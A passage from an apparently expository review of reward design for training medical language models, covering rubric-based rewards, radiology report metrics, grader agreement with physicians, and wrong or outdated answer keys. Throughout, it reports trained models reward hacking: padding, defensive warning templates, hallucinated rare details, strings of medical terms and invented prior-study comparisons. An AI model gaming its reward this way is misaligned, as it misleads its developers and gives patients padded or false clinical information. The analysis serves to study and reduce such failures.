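Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubrics with simpler ways of using an AI judge. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each reference answer into a rubric. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers from the model to each question and scores from GPT-4o-mini. In one baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, it compared the answer with the reference answer before rating it on the same scale.

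In the best rubric method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating, which worked better than adding up weighted verdicts. On HealthBench, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with simple ratings. It had only a small advantage over a model trained with ratings that used a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge rates highly.

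A further experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, makes it easier to see where the gain comes from.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
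| AI-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the simple rating by 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer was enough to gain 7.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge a good answer, and about a third from breaking that answer into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the rating with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

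Case-specific rubrics are expensive if physicians write them. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, had more success with a reusable list. They grouped similar physician-written criteria from HealthBench, reduced them to 29, and had a language model choose which applied to each question. Models trained this way performed about as well on the original HealthBench criteria as models trained on case-specific criteria. Applying all 29 criteria to every question added noise to the reward because some were irrelevant.

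Reusing criteria saves work, but a reusable criterion relies more on the grader's knowledge. "Asks for the baby's age" is easy to check, whereas applying "asks for missing information" requires the grader to know that the age matters here.

### Padding, templates and rare details

A model can learn what rubrics usually reward without learning what a particular patient needs. While training M2, Baichuan noticed that its answers tended to "cover everything", which made them repetitive and slow to read, so it added a bonus for brevity. When most answers to a question are already good, a high-scoring answer of $n$ tokens gets an extra $4/\sqrt{n}$. An answer of 400 tokens would get 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens 0.1. In the example of the baby, that difference of 0.1 is worth 2.5 points, so a digression that made the answer that much longer and earned only 2 points would lower the total reward.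 Answers became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench kept rising.

This evidently didn't solve the problem. In *Baichuan-M3*, Baichuan describes its earlier method as highly susceptible to reward hacking, with results including wordiness, defensive templates and hallucinated details. It blames rubrics that depended only on the question and stayed the same throughout training, which gave the model a predictable target.

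A defensive template for parents might end with a list of reasons to see a doctor: a rash, a stiff neck, trouble breathing, a seizure, a fever that lasts five days, or any fever in a baby under three months. The last item would earn the 10 points for urgent assessment. A tired parent may never read that far, but the grader only checks whether the warning is there. The brevity bonus wouldn't lead the model to drop the list either, because the model would lose more rubric points than it could gain from the bonus.

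Rare details threaten accuracy more directly. Once a model reliably meets the common criteria, it can gain further points mainly from the uncommon ones, so it adds unusual diagnoses and drug interactions, which are also the facts it is most likely to get wrong. M2's answers had a refuted rate of 5.73%. A developer who chose by rubric score alone would also have released the less truthful version of M3, the one without the factuality penalty.

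Rewarding the structure of good reasoning has a similar weakness. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model mainly to choose the right exam answer. It added 1 point for putting the reasoning and the conclusion in separate marked sections, and 0.5 if the conclusion referred back to the reasoning. On MedQA, AI judges counted about twice as many sound medical claims per answer as before training (12.95 against 6.38), but also slightly more hallucinations (0.76 against 0.69). The answers were more accurate per claim, but a reader would still see at least as many false statements in each one.

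### Writing criteria from the model's own mistakes

It is hard to write penalties for mistakes nobody has seen yet. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalty criteria from their AI-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect language models are poor at predicting which errors another model will make.

For M3, Baichuan therefore based its new penalties on the model's actual answers. A core set of criteria still depends only on the question, while a second set changes. To update the second set, the system searches for high-scoring answers with hidden defects. A language model identifies patterns in those answers and drafts new criteria, and human experts decide whether each one is clinically sound and clear enough to apply. For example, if the model had started adding the same list of warnings to every answer, a new criterion might deduct points for warnings unrelated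 to the patient's question.

A criterion enters the reward only if experts approve it and the model often violates it. The system retires the criterion once violations have stayed near zero for several rounds of training. One reason is that a criterion every answer meets can't distinguish between answers, but its weight still counts in the denominator. If the rubric for the baby gained a 10-point criterion that every answer met, the gap between the best answer and the one that only asks the age would shrink from 0.40 to 0.29.

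Retiring a criterion also removes the incentive to keep meeting it. If the warning list earns points under the core criteria, the model could start adding it again once the penalty is gone. Under Baichuan's rules, the criterion could return only after violations had become common, so it would be sensible to keep measuring violations of retired criteria without including them in the reward.

It is hard to tell how much the changing criteria helped. M3's HealthBench score was 5 points higher than M2's, and its refuted rate was less than half as high. But M3 is about seven times as large as M2, and Baichuan changed many other things about the training. The method also depends on somebody recognizing that a high-scoring answer is flawed, which is fairly easy when the flaw is a pointless list of warnings but much harder when it is a subtly wrong dose in fluent prose.

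### Explicit criteria and fallible graders

Defenders of rubrics can reply that these faults came to light because the criteria are explicit. A reward model trained on human preferences scores an answer without giving reasons. With a rubric, a pediatrician can see that an answer loses 10 points for recommending aspirin and object that it should lose all of them. The criteria also seem to help the judges. Gunjal and colleagues paired physician-approved answers with deliberately worsened copies, and judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric. The smallest judges improved most. Rubrics can also be combined with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training with rubrics for open-ended questions and checkable answers for the rest produced better models than training with either alone.

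But an explicit criterion can still express one author's opinion. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question from a doctor who wants to know how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood). One of its two most heavily weighted criteria requires a recommendation of about 150 units over four hours, because the reference answer gave that amount. The question doesn't mention the cause of the acidosis. If it were diabetes, guidelines would generally reserve bicarbonate for more acidic blood than this patient's. A doctor who asked about the cause before recommending a dose would lose those points. Physicians often disagree about diagnosis and treatment, and when they do, a rubric gives higher scores to answers that match its writer's view.

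The grader can also misapply a sound rubric. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, using 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models in seven published studies. They gave AI graders the same answers and the published rubrics. The table shows how often the best AI grader for each task agreed with the physicians.

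| Cases | Physicians with each other | Best AI grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Teaching cases from the same journal | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

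These figures overstate how well the graders would perform in practice, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. On the landmark cases, where the rubric has 19 points, Claude agreed with physicians 28% of the time and GPT-5 30%. None of the AI graders matched the physicians on all five tasks. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria are probably easier to apply than a 19-point scale, so OpenAI's more favorable result for GPT-4.1 may still be right for HealthBench.

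A grader that is equally strict with every answer does little harm in GRPO. If it takes 15 points off each one, the group's average also falls by 15, and the advantages stay the same. Buckley and colleagues found less regular disagreements between Claude and physicians. Claude gave the journal's diagnostic puzzles an average of 71%, compared with 88% from the physicians, but gave the emergency cases 82%, compared with their 78%. If a grader is similarly inconsistent between answers to the same question, training will favor the wrong answers.

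Training the grader on a few examples of physicians' scores helped more than changing its instructions. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on between 2 and 46 cases per task to make a grader called PrecepTron. Its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases and from 82% to 92% on the diagnostic puzzles. Including five scored examples in the prompt instead lowered agreement on the teaching cases from 76% to 67%. A hospital could use the same fine-tuning method to make a grader that reflects its own doctors' standards. That grader would also reproduce their mistakes, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that PrecepTron has learned some of its physicians' leniency.

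Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to test how much of a case a model needs to read before it scores well. They gave GPT-5 only the opening of 50 recent diagnostic puzzles, at most 50 tokens of a text that typically has about 1,600. GPT-5 solved 42% of the cases when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in its list of ten, and 12% when only its first diagnosis counted. With the same 50 tokens, it reached at least 80% of the maximum score on four out of five questions about treatment and care. They suggest that the questions may give away key details, and that the rubrics may reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. A list of ten possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor who is deciding which tests to order, but a model can get credit for it before it has read the patient's test results.

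## Rewarding clinical content in radiology reports

Radiologists describe each chest X-ray in a written report, so developers training a model to write reports can compare each of its attempts with an expert's version. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, contains more than 200,000 of these reports. Researchers therefore had to decide early on whether to compare wording or clinical content.

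BLEU and ROUGE-L score a generated report by how closely its wording matches a reference report. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the generated report's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order. Suppose the reference says "There is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion", meaning that neither air nor fluid has collected around the lungs. If the model drops "no", the meaning is reversed, but every remaining word still matches, so the sentence scores 0.51 on BLEU and 0.92 on ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match. A correct version, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", scores only 0.50 on ROUGE-L. It scores 0 on BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

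In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) used RL to raise a model's CIDEr score, which measures overlap with radiologists' reports and gives more weight to rarer phrases. On MIMIC-CXR, this model had the best overlap scores of the models compared. Its reports agreed with the radiologists' about which conditions were present 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% for declaring every patient healthy. A model that never saw the X-rays scored 0.272 on ROUGE, another overlap measure, against 0.307 for the CIDEr-trained model, because radiologists use many of the same stock sentences.

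### From disease labels to graphs

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward for clinical content. A rule-based program called CheXpert reads both reports and labels each condition on a fixed list as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The reward converts each label into a probability of disease: 1 for positive, 0.5 for uncertain, and 0 for negative or not mentioned. With $p_g$ for the generated report and $p_r$ for the reference, each condition earns

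$$r = p_g\,p_r + (1-p_g)(1-p_r)$$

For each condition, the reward is 1 if the generated report agrees with the reference and 0 if it disagrees. With this reward and CIDEr together, agreement on conditions rose to 86.7%. Precision, the share of reported conditions that were also in the reference, rose from 41.9% to 58.6%. But recall, the share of the reference's conditions that the model reported, fell from 36.0% to 23.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward, which optimizes accuracy when most conditions are absent. A report also scores the same for not mentioning a condition as for ruling it out. And if the reference is uncertain, the reward is 0.5 whatever the model writes, so it gives the model no signal about when to hedge.

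In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed list with a program that extracts the names of diseases and body parts. Their first reward is the extracted terms' F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It doesn't detect a missing "no", since the terms stay the same. Their second reward therefore uses an entailment model to reject terms in sentences that contradict the reference.

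The main result was a 22.1-point gain in F1 on five common conditions, from 34.6 for an earlier system to 56.7. The new rewards accounted for little of this gain. Miura and colleagues' network scored 44.7 before any RL and 54.9 with BERTScore as the reward, so adding the term-matching reward contributed only 1.8 points. The contradiction check left F1 at 56.7 but raised precision from 46.3% to 50.3% and lowered recall from 73.2% to 65.1%, meaning the model reported fewer nonexistent diseases but missed more real ones.

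Two radiologists also compared 100 pairs of reports with the references. They preferred the new model's report in 36.5% of comparisons and the earlier system's in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. However, Miura and colleagues used the version of the new model trained with BERTScore alone, so the result is not evidence for either of the new rewards.

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) bases its reward on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports in which radiologists marked body parts, observations and the relations between them. Each observation is labeled definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain. A model trained on these reports turns any report into a graph, and the reward is the F1 score between the graphs of the generated report and the reference report. The table applies each approach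 to the two sentences above, assuming the programs make no errors and counting only the two conditions the sentences mention.

| What the reward compares | "There is pneumothorax or pleural effusion" | "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|
| Disease labels | 0 | 1 |
| Medical terms | 1 | 1 |
| Medical terms, with contradiction check | 0 | 1 |
| RadGraph terms, with presence or absence | 0.33 | 1 |

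The wrong sentence keeps a third of the RadGraph score because "pleural", which names a body part, still matches. The best version of the reward also checked whether each term had some relation to another term. It raised F1 on the five conditions from 44.8 to 62.2, and on average radiologists preferred its reports to those from Miura and colleagues' system. A version that required the exact relation reached only 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect it was too strict, since it gave no credit for partly correct relations.

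The model also stopped expressing uncertainty correctly. It recovered none of the terms the references marked as uncertain and turned 30% of them into definite statements. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" where the radiologist meant "possible pneumonia" might start treatment instead of ordering another test.

Delbrouck and colleagues found that they had to keep fluency in the reward, because a model rewarded only for matching terms learns to write ungrammatical strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They therefore gave BERTScore the same weight as the RadGraph reward and kept a small weight on next-word prediction.

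### HiMed-RL

A more recent design also keeps a reward for wording but reduces its weight during training. Wang, Gao and colleagues, in *Beyond N-grams* (AAAI 2026), trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, using GRPO with 16 reports per case. Their method, HiMed-RL, has three levels:

- The word level is BLEU, which they include for fluency.
- The concept level adds ROUGE-L, a similar score called METEOR that accepts synonyms, and a capped bonus for using terms from a list of medical keywords.
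- The diagnosis level is a language model that compares the report with the reference and grades its accuracy, relevance and completeness.

The first two levels and a small reward for correct formatting form $R_{\text{low}}$, and the language model's grades form $R_{\text{judge}}$. At training step $t$, the total is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{low}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{10{,}000},\; 0.1\right)$$

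The judge has no weight at the start, half the weight at step 5,000, and 90% from step 9,000 onward. Wang and colleagues compare this schedule to a radiologist who first learns to state basic facts and then to make diagnoses. But the "concept" level is mostly word overlap, and by ROUGE-L the sentence without "no" scores higher than the correct one. The keyword bonus doesn't depend on the reference, so a report that mentions "pneumothorax" gets it whether or not the patient has one.

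Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model wrote a report that earned a high word-level reward, even though it described widespread opacities in the lungs and then said the lungs were clear. It also diagnosed pneumonia and heart failure, contrary to the reference. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking by piling up medical terms. After they gave the judge more weight, the model's report for the same case was coherent and closely matched the reference.

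They measured clinical quality with RaTEScore, which compares the medical terms in two reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the model scored 0.544, compared with 0.532 for the best competitor. The schedule also did better than fixed equal weights, which scored 0.525. On PadChest, a collection not used in training, they report a 12.1% improvement over the second-best model, from 0.331 to 0.371. However, their table includes another model at 0.348, which would make the improvement about 6.6%.

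The judge's contribution is harder to assess. Adding it raised ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR from 0.258 to 0.271, but ROUGE-L is an overlap score and already part of the reward. A count of clinical errors with and without the judge would have been more informative. BLEU is also harder to justify here than BERTScore was in 2022, because a judge that evaluates the whole report can penalize a string of disconnected terms. BLEU measures similarity to one radiologist's phrasing, which is a poor measure of readability.

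### Does a reward for medical terms teach facts?

In *MEDFACT-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward for medical terms to train a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. For each question, GPT-4 extracts a few concepts, and the model earns 0.2 points for each one that appears in its response. In their example, a question about whether an X-ray shows infected or congested lungs yields "lung infection", "congestion" and "chest radiography". The model also earns points for the right answer, the right format, and reasoning that agrees with its answer.

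The concepts in Li and colleagues' "fact" reward come from the question, not from the image or the correct answer. A response that says the X-ray shows infection and congestion would apparently earn the same 0.6 points as one that says it shows neither, and a model could earn all 0.6 points by repeating the question.

Even so, adding the reward raised F1 on a set of chest X-ray questions from 90.44 to 93.99. F1 here depends only on the yes-or-no answers, so using more medical words can't have raised it directly. Accuracy also rose, by about 50 correct answers out of 2,573 questions. The reward may have helped because naming the condition in question keeps the model's reasoning on the relevant part of the image. The gain could also be ordinary variation between training runs, since Li and colleagues give one result for each setup, and only for this dataset.

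The reward for medical terms therefore seems to teach vocabulary, while any facts come from the reward for correct answers. A useful control would give the same points for repeating ordinary words from the question. If F1 rose just as much, the medical content of the terms would not explain the gain.

### How well the scores match radiologists' judgment

Researchers usually test these scores on ReXVal, a set of 50 X-ray studies. Each study has a reference report and four candidates, chosen for high scores on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert (a successor to CheXpert) and RadGraph F1 respectively, according to *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023). Six radiologists counted the errors in each candidate and marked which were clinically significant.

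The usual measure of agreement between a score and radiologists is Kendall's tau. It is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means they rank three pairs in four in the same order.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) calculated tau for significant errors separately in each of the four groups of candidates. They also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases that check whether a score ranks reports as three chest radiologists do. GREEN and CRIMSON both use language models to find and classify errors, but CRIMSON also takes into account the patient's age and the reason for the scan.

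| Score | Tau, lowest to highest group | RadJudge cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 | 4 of 30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 | 2 of 30 |
| CheXbert | 0.18–0.46 | 8 of 30 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41–0.64 | 5 of 30 |
| RaTEScore | 0.39–0.57 | 8 of 30 |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | 10 of 30 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 30 of 30 |

ROUGE-L agrees with radiologists better than CheXbert in every group, and about as well as RadGraph. With only 50 reports per group, the smaller differences could be noise. But the result is less of a defense of word overlap than it appears. The candidates in ReXVal are existing reports that radiologists wrote for other patients, and no model had trained on ROUGE-L to produce them. In such reports, similar wording usually does mean similar findings. Once training rewards ROUGE-L, a model can raise the overlap without getting the findings right, as Liu and colleagues' CIDEr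 model did. ROUGE-L's two passes on RadJudge show how easily the link breaks. (CRIMSON's perfect score is less impressive, since the same team built both the score and the test.)

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test with 624 model-written reports. The method extracts the findings from both reports, pairs them up, and counts the significant errors. On these reports, its tau was 0.52, more than twice that of the best earlier metric. On ReXVal, its tau for all errors was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. Asking the same language model for an error count in a single step worked about as well, so the main advantage of RadMatch is that a radiologist can check each error it counts. When radiologists did so, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors but only 75% of those it had called significant.

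Part of that gap reflects disagreement among radiologists. On CT reports, tau between radiologists was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones.

A score can agree well with radiologists and still be unsafe to use as a reward. Corbière and colleagues point out that when an earlier project trained a model with GREEN as the judge, reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. RadMatch counts only errors, including omissions of important findings, so repeating a correct finding doesn't improve the score.

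Corbière and colleagues also used RadMatch to compare current models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal, and the models rarely did clearly better. On MIMIC-CXR, the template made 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model made 2.08. Across three chest X-ray collections, only 6 of 30 results were clearly better than the template's. On CT scans, 38 of 41 were clearly worse, mainly because the models added findings that the references didn't support. For example, one CT model reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the reference described a prostate.

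### When the reference report is a poor guide

All these scores treat the radiologist's report as correct and complete, but it often contains information that isn't in the image. Radiologists routinely compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' model received only the current images, yet it wrote "as compared to the previous radiograph, there is no relevant change". The phrase is common in reference reports, so rewarding overlap with them encourages the model to invent the comparison.

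Scores based on error counts can create a similar problem. GREEN's instructions, printed in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), list six types of error, including leaving out a comparison with an earlier study. A model given only one image can't avoid this error without making up a comparison. Developers could remove comparisons from the reference reports or give the model the earlier images. Providing the images is more useful to a doctor who needs to know whether a patient's pneumonia is clearing.

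References also leave out findings. One radiologist may mention harmless age-related changes in the spine while another doesn't. If the model mentions them and the reference doesn't, a simple comparison counts a true statement as a hallucination. CRIMSON gives such findings no weight, and Baharoon and colleagues use the patient's age to identify them. For example, calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 but may need attention at 25.

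Ignoring harmless findings doesn't help when the radiologist has missed something important, because RadMatch would count the model's correct finding as a significant error. A reward based on RadMatch would train the model to miss the same thing. Corbière and colleagues checked whether radiologists' omissions could explain the poor CT results. On two of the four CT collections, between 43% and 69% of even the most favorable model's unsupported findings would have to be acceptable for it to match the template's score. That seems unlikely, though the check didn't measure how many of the findings were true.

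The direct solution is to grade reports against the images. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists graded both the original and the generated reports for 97 studies this way, by the same standard. Reinforcement learning would need such grades for many thousands of new reports, far more than radiologists could read. A smaller set of grades could still show how often the reference reports are wrong, and whether a model trained on them has learned to repeat their omissions.

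## Why correctness is hard to specify in medicine

Every reward described so far compares a model's answer with a reference that people accept as correct, such as an exam key, a guideline, a physician's rubric or a radiologist's report. These references can be wrong, out of date, or correct for only some patients, and a model trained on them also learns their mistakes.

### When experts disagree

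Suppose five dermatologists look at a photo of a dark spot on someone's skin. Three think it is a harmless mole, and two think it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Developers usually treat the majority view as the correct answer, so a model scores best by being certain that the spot is a mole.

The Brier score can use all five opinions instead. If the model gives "mole" a confidence of $q$, its average loss is

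$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$$

| Stated confidence in "mole" | Loss with the majority key | Average loss over the five opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If the model is scored against all five opinions, its loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 60%, and a patient who saw that figure would know there is real doubt. Scoring it against only the majority opinion rewards it for giving a higher probability, which hides that doubt.

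*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of disagreement. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labeling process, for example when a doctor is inexperienced or struggles with the software. More doctors or better training can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limits of the evidence, so extra opinions won't help if, for example, a photo doesn't show enough to tell a mole from a melanoma.

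One method replaces the single correct label with a set of probabilities for the possible diagnoses. A handful of opinions leaves those probabilities uncertain, so the method draws many plausible versions of them and counts how often the same diagnosis ranks first. Suppose three of five dermatologists diagnose a mole and two suspect melanoma. A simple version of this calculation, starting with no preference for either diagnosis, ranks mole first 66% of the time. If fifty dermatologists split 30 to 20, the figure rises to 92%. The extra opinions make it clearer which diagnosis most dermatologists favor, but 40% of them still suspect melanoma.

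Stutz and colleagues applied the method to skin photos for which doctors had ranked the possible conditions. Much of the dataset had significant uncertainty, and the usual evaluation, which accepts only the top-ranked condition, severely overestimated how well AI classifiers performed. Because the doctors' reliability is hard to measure, Stutz and colleagues varied their assumption about it, which changed the results by several percentage points.

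Even a perfect record of expert opinion is a limited reference, because a diagnosis favored by 60% of dermatologists does not necessarily have a 60% chance of being correct. A reward based on opinions trains a model to predict what dermatologists will say, and a biopsy may show that the minority was right. Where biopsy results exist, they make a better answer key. Where they don't, developers could ask the experts what to do next instead of asking for a diagnosis. If two of five dermatologists suspect melanoma, all five would probably agree that the spot needs a biopsy, so an answer key that records the next step may be more reliable.

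### Errors in answer keys

Some answer keys are wrong even where experts would readily agree on the right answer. For *MedicalAgentsBench*, a set of difficult medical questions, the developers asked medical students to remove faulty items. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes one such item, a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, whose key contradicted established knowledge.

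The best evidence on MedQA comes from *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions and assessed the official answer. When verdicts had to be unanimous, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. When a majority was enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The estimated share of bad questions therefore depends heavily on how many physicians have to object.

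Answer keys seem to be less accurate for hard questions, though it is difficult to say how much less. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. Two practicing clinicians matched the key on 50.7% and 58.8% of the questions, and neither matched it on 97. The key is probably wrong on some of those 97, but the clinicians may also have made mistakes, because the questions were deliberately hard and MedQA assumes American practice, while they had trained in the UK.

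Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for suspicious answer keys by testing twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight gave the same "wrong" answer. They then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 612 questions. It flagged 65 of the 107 that every model had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and none of a sample of 60 that every model had answered correctly. It flagged most of these 125 questions as ambiguous or as having another defensible answer, and only 22 as having a wrong key. No clinician checked the audit, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

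Removing the 125 questions barely changed the ranking of the models, which is reassuring for choosing between models but less so for training one. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times during GRPO training, and 15 of the answers are medically right but the answer key is wrong. The one answer that matches the key gets an advantage of +3.9, while each right answer gets −0.26. The advantage for matching a wrong key is larger when fewer of the model's answers match it, so training reinforces rare mistakes most strongly.

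*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much bad labels harm training, using MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts for the labels and short programs to do the arithmetic. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, another protein in the blood. One of the programs counted an item twice when adding up the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

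Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each label five times without seeing the original, and generally accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched 37 of the new labels and 10 of the original ones.

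Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, changing only the labels. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Training on the flawed original labels raised this to 38.4%, and training on the new labels raised it to 51.9%. The 13.5-point gap is larger than a developer should expect overall, because these were the cases where the two sets of labels differed most. On all 887 test cases with a new label, the gap was 8.7 points, though there the new labels also served as the answer key.

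This approach uses physicians' time where it is most likely to change a label. It can miss errors that appear in both the old and new labels, and five runs of one model are likely to make some of the same errors. Ye and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to be "living documents", with numbered versions and regular corrections.

### Answers that expire

An answer key can also become wrong as medical evidence changes. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against giving peanuts to children at high risk of allergies before age three. In 2015, the LEAP trial found that feeding peanut to high-risk babies cut their rate of peanut allergy at age five by about 80%. Training a model on an answer key from 2000 would penalize it for recommending peanut for these babies, even though doing so reduces their risk of the allergy.

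A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an accepted practice is useless or harmful. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or was worse. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so this doesn't mean that 40% of medicine is wrong. But reversals are common enough to make it risky to train a model on an undated answer key.

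Outdated answer keys are harder to find than careless ones. Of the 125 questions Claude Opus 5.5 flagged, it called only 3 outdated, but the audit concentrated on questions that models got wrong or disagreed about. If the models all learned the old advice from the same textbooks, they would match the outdated key, and the audit would be less likely to check the question. Tests for outdated knowledge are also scarce. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a medical hallucination benchmark, includes superseded guidelines among its traps, but in only 96 of its 4,695 samples.

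Developers can store each answer key with its source, the source's date and a review date. When a guideline changes, they can find every question that depends on it and stop using those questions until someone has checked them. The documents that a fact verifier searches need similar upkeep. If they include both the old and new peanut advice, the verifier could mark either one as Supported. Removing or labeling superseded guidelines would prevent this.

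### Clinicians, guidelines and patients

Current guidelines sometimes disagree. Suppose a healthy 42-year-old woman asks whether she should have a mammogram. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends one every two years from age 40 to 74, while England's National Health Service invites women every three years, starting at about 50. An answer key with only "yes" or only "not yet" would teach a model to give some women the wrong advice for where they live.

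Agreement with clinicians is another possible standard. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied 80 patients in Berlin with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve through open surgery or through a thin tube called a catheter. A team of heart specialists had chosen one of these treatments for each patient, and Roeschl and colleagues treated that choice as correct.

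The team chose the catheter for 56 patients, so a model that always recommended it would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Roeschl and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models read the original medical reports, the best model scored 0.22. When they read short summaries written by physicians and an extract from the guideline, the best scored 0.63.

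Roeschl and colleagues also turned the 2021 European guideline into a simple flowchart. The flowchart did about as well as the best language models, so it also disagreed with the specialists on some patients. Yet when the researchers reviewed the specialists' decisions, they found no substantial departures from the guideline. The flowchart probably disagreed with the specialists because a guideline leaves room for judgment that a flowchart doesn't capture. The researchers acknowledge that a reference made by a team of physicians is always somewhat subjective.

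One patient was a 72-year-old woman with a low surgical risk and no other relevant illness. The specialists chose surgery, in line with the 2021 guideline, which recommended it for low-risk patients under 75. In 2025, the European societies lowered that age to 70. A model that followed the newer guideline would recommend the catheter and be marked wrong. The American guideline of 2020 leaves the choice to patients aged 65 to 80 and their doctors, so neither answer would be wrong under it.

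The study doesn't report how the patients fared, so it can't show whether the specialists, the flowchart or the models would have helped them most. A model could match the specialists perfectly and repeat their mistakes, or follow the guideline exactly and give poor advice to a patient unlike those in the trials the guideline is based on. Measuring benefit requires outcomes from many patients, because a good decision can still have a bad result in a single case.

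Developers can at least record which standard an answer key represents. A key for the valve question could list the guideline, its year, the country and the patients it covers, and could accept either treatment where the guideline does. If the advice depends on the user's country and the country is unclear, the reward could favor an answer that explains how the advice differs between countries. Reporting such a score as "agreement with the 2021 European guideline" instead of "accuracy" would also help.

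### When the right response is another question

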